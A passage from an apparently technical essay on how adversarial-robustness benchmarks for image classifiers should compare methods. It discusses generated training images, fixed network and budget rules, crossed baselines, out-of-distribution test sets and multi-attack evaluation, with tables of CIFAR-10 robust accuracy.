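| 100,000 | 58.85% | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | −0.80 |
| 1 million | 63.35% | +0.15 |
| 50 million | 64.53% | −0.02 |

One million images would be a sensible choice. They prevent robust overfitting in a run of this length and provide 88% of the gain that 50 million provide. Uncompressed, they take up about 3 gigabytes, while the larger set takes up about 150.

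The pool has to be a fixed file, because naming a generator doesn't specify which of its images to use or how to filter them. In the experiment by Sehwag and colleagues, the choice of images from a single generator changed robust accuracy by up to four points. Gowal and colleagues kept only the most confidently labelled fifth of their BigGAN and VDVAE images but did not filter their DDPM images this way.

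A shared pool would leave out progress in image generation, which would need its own list. The ranking might also change without the pool. For example, IDBH, an augmentation scheme designed for adversarial training, does better than five alternatives when there are no additional images. With a million EDM images, however, Wang and colleagues measured 63.24% for IDBH and 63.35% for ordinary padding, cropping and flipping.

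### One network and one training budget

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) is the strictest recent example. It covers fast adversarial training, which mostly replaces the usual multi-step attack during training with a single step. Pan also led the study that questioned the similarity between generated images and the test set.

Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 methods in one codebase and banned both external and generated images. They used each method to train a ResNet-18 (a PreActResNet-18 on TinyImageNet) for 100 epochs in batches of 128, with three runs each. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for four of them. PGD training is plain adversarial training, and LIET and NuAT are fast methods.

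| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 6,954 s |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 s |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 2,605 s |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 2,937 s |

These results show that a comparison can include a weak baseline even under strict rules. LIET beats plain PGD training by 5.66 points on CIFAR-10 but trails PGD training with weight averaging by 0.50. Pan and Yao describe weight averaging as part of the common setup for all methods, but the 6.16-point gap between the two PGD rows suggests that the plain PGD row lacks it. They also helped develop LIET, so it is useful that their code is public.

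Using the same settings for every method can put some at a disadvantage. NuAT ranks second on CIFAR-10 but last on the other two datasets, where separate tuning might have helped it. Training for the same number of epochs also doesn't mean using the same amount of compute, since PGD training takes more than twice as long as LIET.

The approach takes little compute. By the published times, training all 21 methods three times on CIFAR-10 took about 52 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what it took to train one WRN-28-10 for 2,400 epochs, although the hardware may differ. However, such a benchmark doesn't show whether a method still helps a larger network or one trained on millions of generated images.

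### Five entries ranked again

The table uses five CIFAR-10 entries to show how much the choice of comparison rule matters. The third column ranks each entry among those that use the same kind of additional images, as identified by RobustBench's marks and footnotes. The last column replaces each score with a published result for the same approach on a WRN-28-10 trained on about 20 million images, counting repeats.

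| Entry | Leaderboard | Separate lists | Same network and similar budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16, 50M generated | 70.69% (5th) | generated, 4th of 22 | 64.53% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WRN-70-16, 1M generated | 64.20% (17th) | generated, 9th of 22 | 60.73% |
| "Proper definition" method, WRN-70-16, 1M generated | 63.35% (20th) | generated, 12th of 22 | 61.04% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020), WRN-28-10, external | 62.76% (23rd) | external, 10th of 26 | 62.76% |
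| Gowal and colleagues (2020), WRN-70-16, none | 57.14% (47th) | none, 7th of 50 | 54.44% |

Separate lists help the last entry most, because it moves from the middle of the leaderboard to seventh place among models trained without additional images. The entry with external images would rank sixth on its list if the four higher entries that contain networks trained on generated images were moved to a different list.

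Fixing the network and budget reverses the order of the middle three entries. The model with external images rises from fourth to second of the five because it already used the smaller network. The leader stays first, but its advantage over the next entry falls from 6.49 points to 1.77.

These are existing runs, so the budgets match only roughly. The run by Rebuffi and colleagues may have had twice the intended budget, which would make its fourth place more secure. The "proper definition" method's small lead over that run may be chance. Wang and colleagues list slightly higher scores for the "proper definition" method than RobustBench does, but the order reverses with either set of scores.

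The entries in the last column still differ in their training images. Banning additional images would remove that difference, but it would in effect leave only two methods to compare, TRADES and the "proper definition" method, because four of the five entries use TRADES with similar settings. Wang et al. and Gowal et al. each measured about 54.4% for this TRADES recipe without additional images.

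### A crossed baseline with every submission

A leaderboard could require each group to run a crossed experiment, like the one Gowal and colleagues ran on TRADES and MART in 2020, with a well-tuned standard method as the baseline.

The experiment takes 12 runs, three in each of its four settings. Maintainers could halve that by doing the six runs of the standard method once and publishing the results. The other six runs would take nearly six days for a WRN-28-10 on four A100 GPUs, at 400 epochs each. Gowal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in 22 minutes and a WRN-28-10 in 2.5 hours. At that ratio, the six runs would take about 20 hours for a ResNet-18.

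The interaction combines four averages, so with $n$ runs per setting and a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, its own standard deviation is

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For $n = 3$ and $s = 0.25$ points, this is 0.29 points. The experiment would clearly detect a loss as large as MART's 1.29 points but could easily miss a loss of 0.3 points.

The standard method needs separate tuning for each amount of data. Earlier work found that batches of 128 worked best on the original CIFAR-10 images, but Wang and colleagues did better with much larger batches once they added generated images. Label smoothing also needs retuning. Pan and Yao use 0.4 throughout, but with a million generated images, Wang and colleagues measured 62.87% robust accuracy at 0.4 and 63.35% at 0.1. If a group tunes only its new method, the gain it reports could come from the settings rather than the method.

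### Other test images

All these comparisons can use the same 10,000 test images, so none of them would show whether a score reflects the training data's similarity to the test set. Pan and colleagues urge checks on other test data for this reason, and *OODRobustBench* already provides some of these checks.

Research on language models offers a way to measure the problem. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (2026) defines an Inflation Score, the amount by which added training data widens the gap between accuracy on a benchmark, $B$, and accuracy on a comparable held-out set, $H$:

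$$(B_1 - H_1) - (B_0 - H_0)$$

The subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the added data. In these experiments, generated data that resembled the benchmark could inflate scores as much as training on the test set. The affected models also did much worse on school mathematics problems rewritten with different stories but the same solution steps.

The formula gives 2.14 points for generated images and 2.11 for external photographs when applied to the *OODRobustBench* figures for the WRN-70-16. On its own, the score for generated images looks like inflation, which is misleading because the shifted test sets are harder than CIFAR-10 and the gap normally widens as models improve.

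New test images have to be photographs, because generated ones can be far too easy. When Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 only on BigGAN images, its robust accuracy was 43.34% on the CIFAR-10 test set and 51.61 points higher on new BigGAN images. With DDPM images, the difference was 5.74 points. Most of the effort in this check goes into collecting and labelling enough suitable photographs.

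### Other attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, kept the CIFAR-10 test images and varied the attack. They tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Their main score for a model $f$ averages its accuracy relative to a specialist:

$$\mathrm{CR}(f) = 100 \cdot \operatorname*{average}_{P}\; \frac{\mathrm{acc}(f, P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ is the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained specifically against attack $P$. The leaderboard follows the RobustBench convention on additional images, so its second-ranked entry has a cross under "Extra data" and a note about one million synthetic images. The first-ranked entry scores 67.76 with external data, and the third scores 63.54 with the same method and network but no external data.

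Dai and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks with and without a million of the DDPM images that Gowal and colleagues released. The generated images raised the average score. In networks trained against LPIPS attacks, which limit how different an image looks rather than how far each pixel changes, they improved the worst-case score on six of the nine attack types. They did not improve it on elastic distortions, and they significantly lowered it on StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly out of position, and ReColor, which changes colours.

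It is unclear whether RobustBench entries have the same weakness, since their training limits the change to each pixel. When Dai and colleagues trained networks that way, generated images again raised the average score and left the worst-case score about the same. The training budgets may also have differed. Each batch in the runs with generated images held 150 original and 350 generated images, so if an epoch means one pass through the original images, those runs had more than three times the usual budget.
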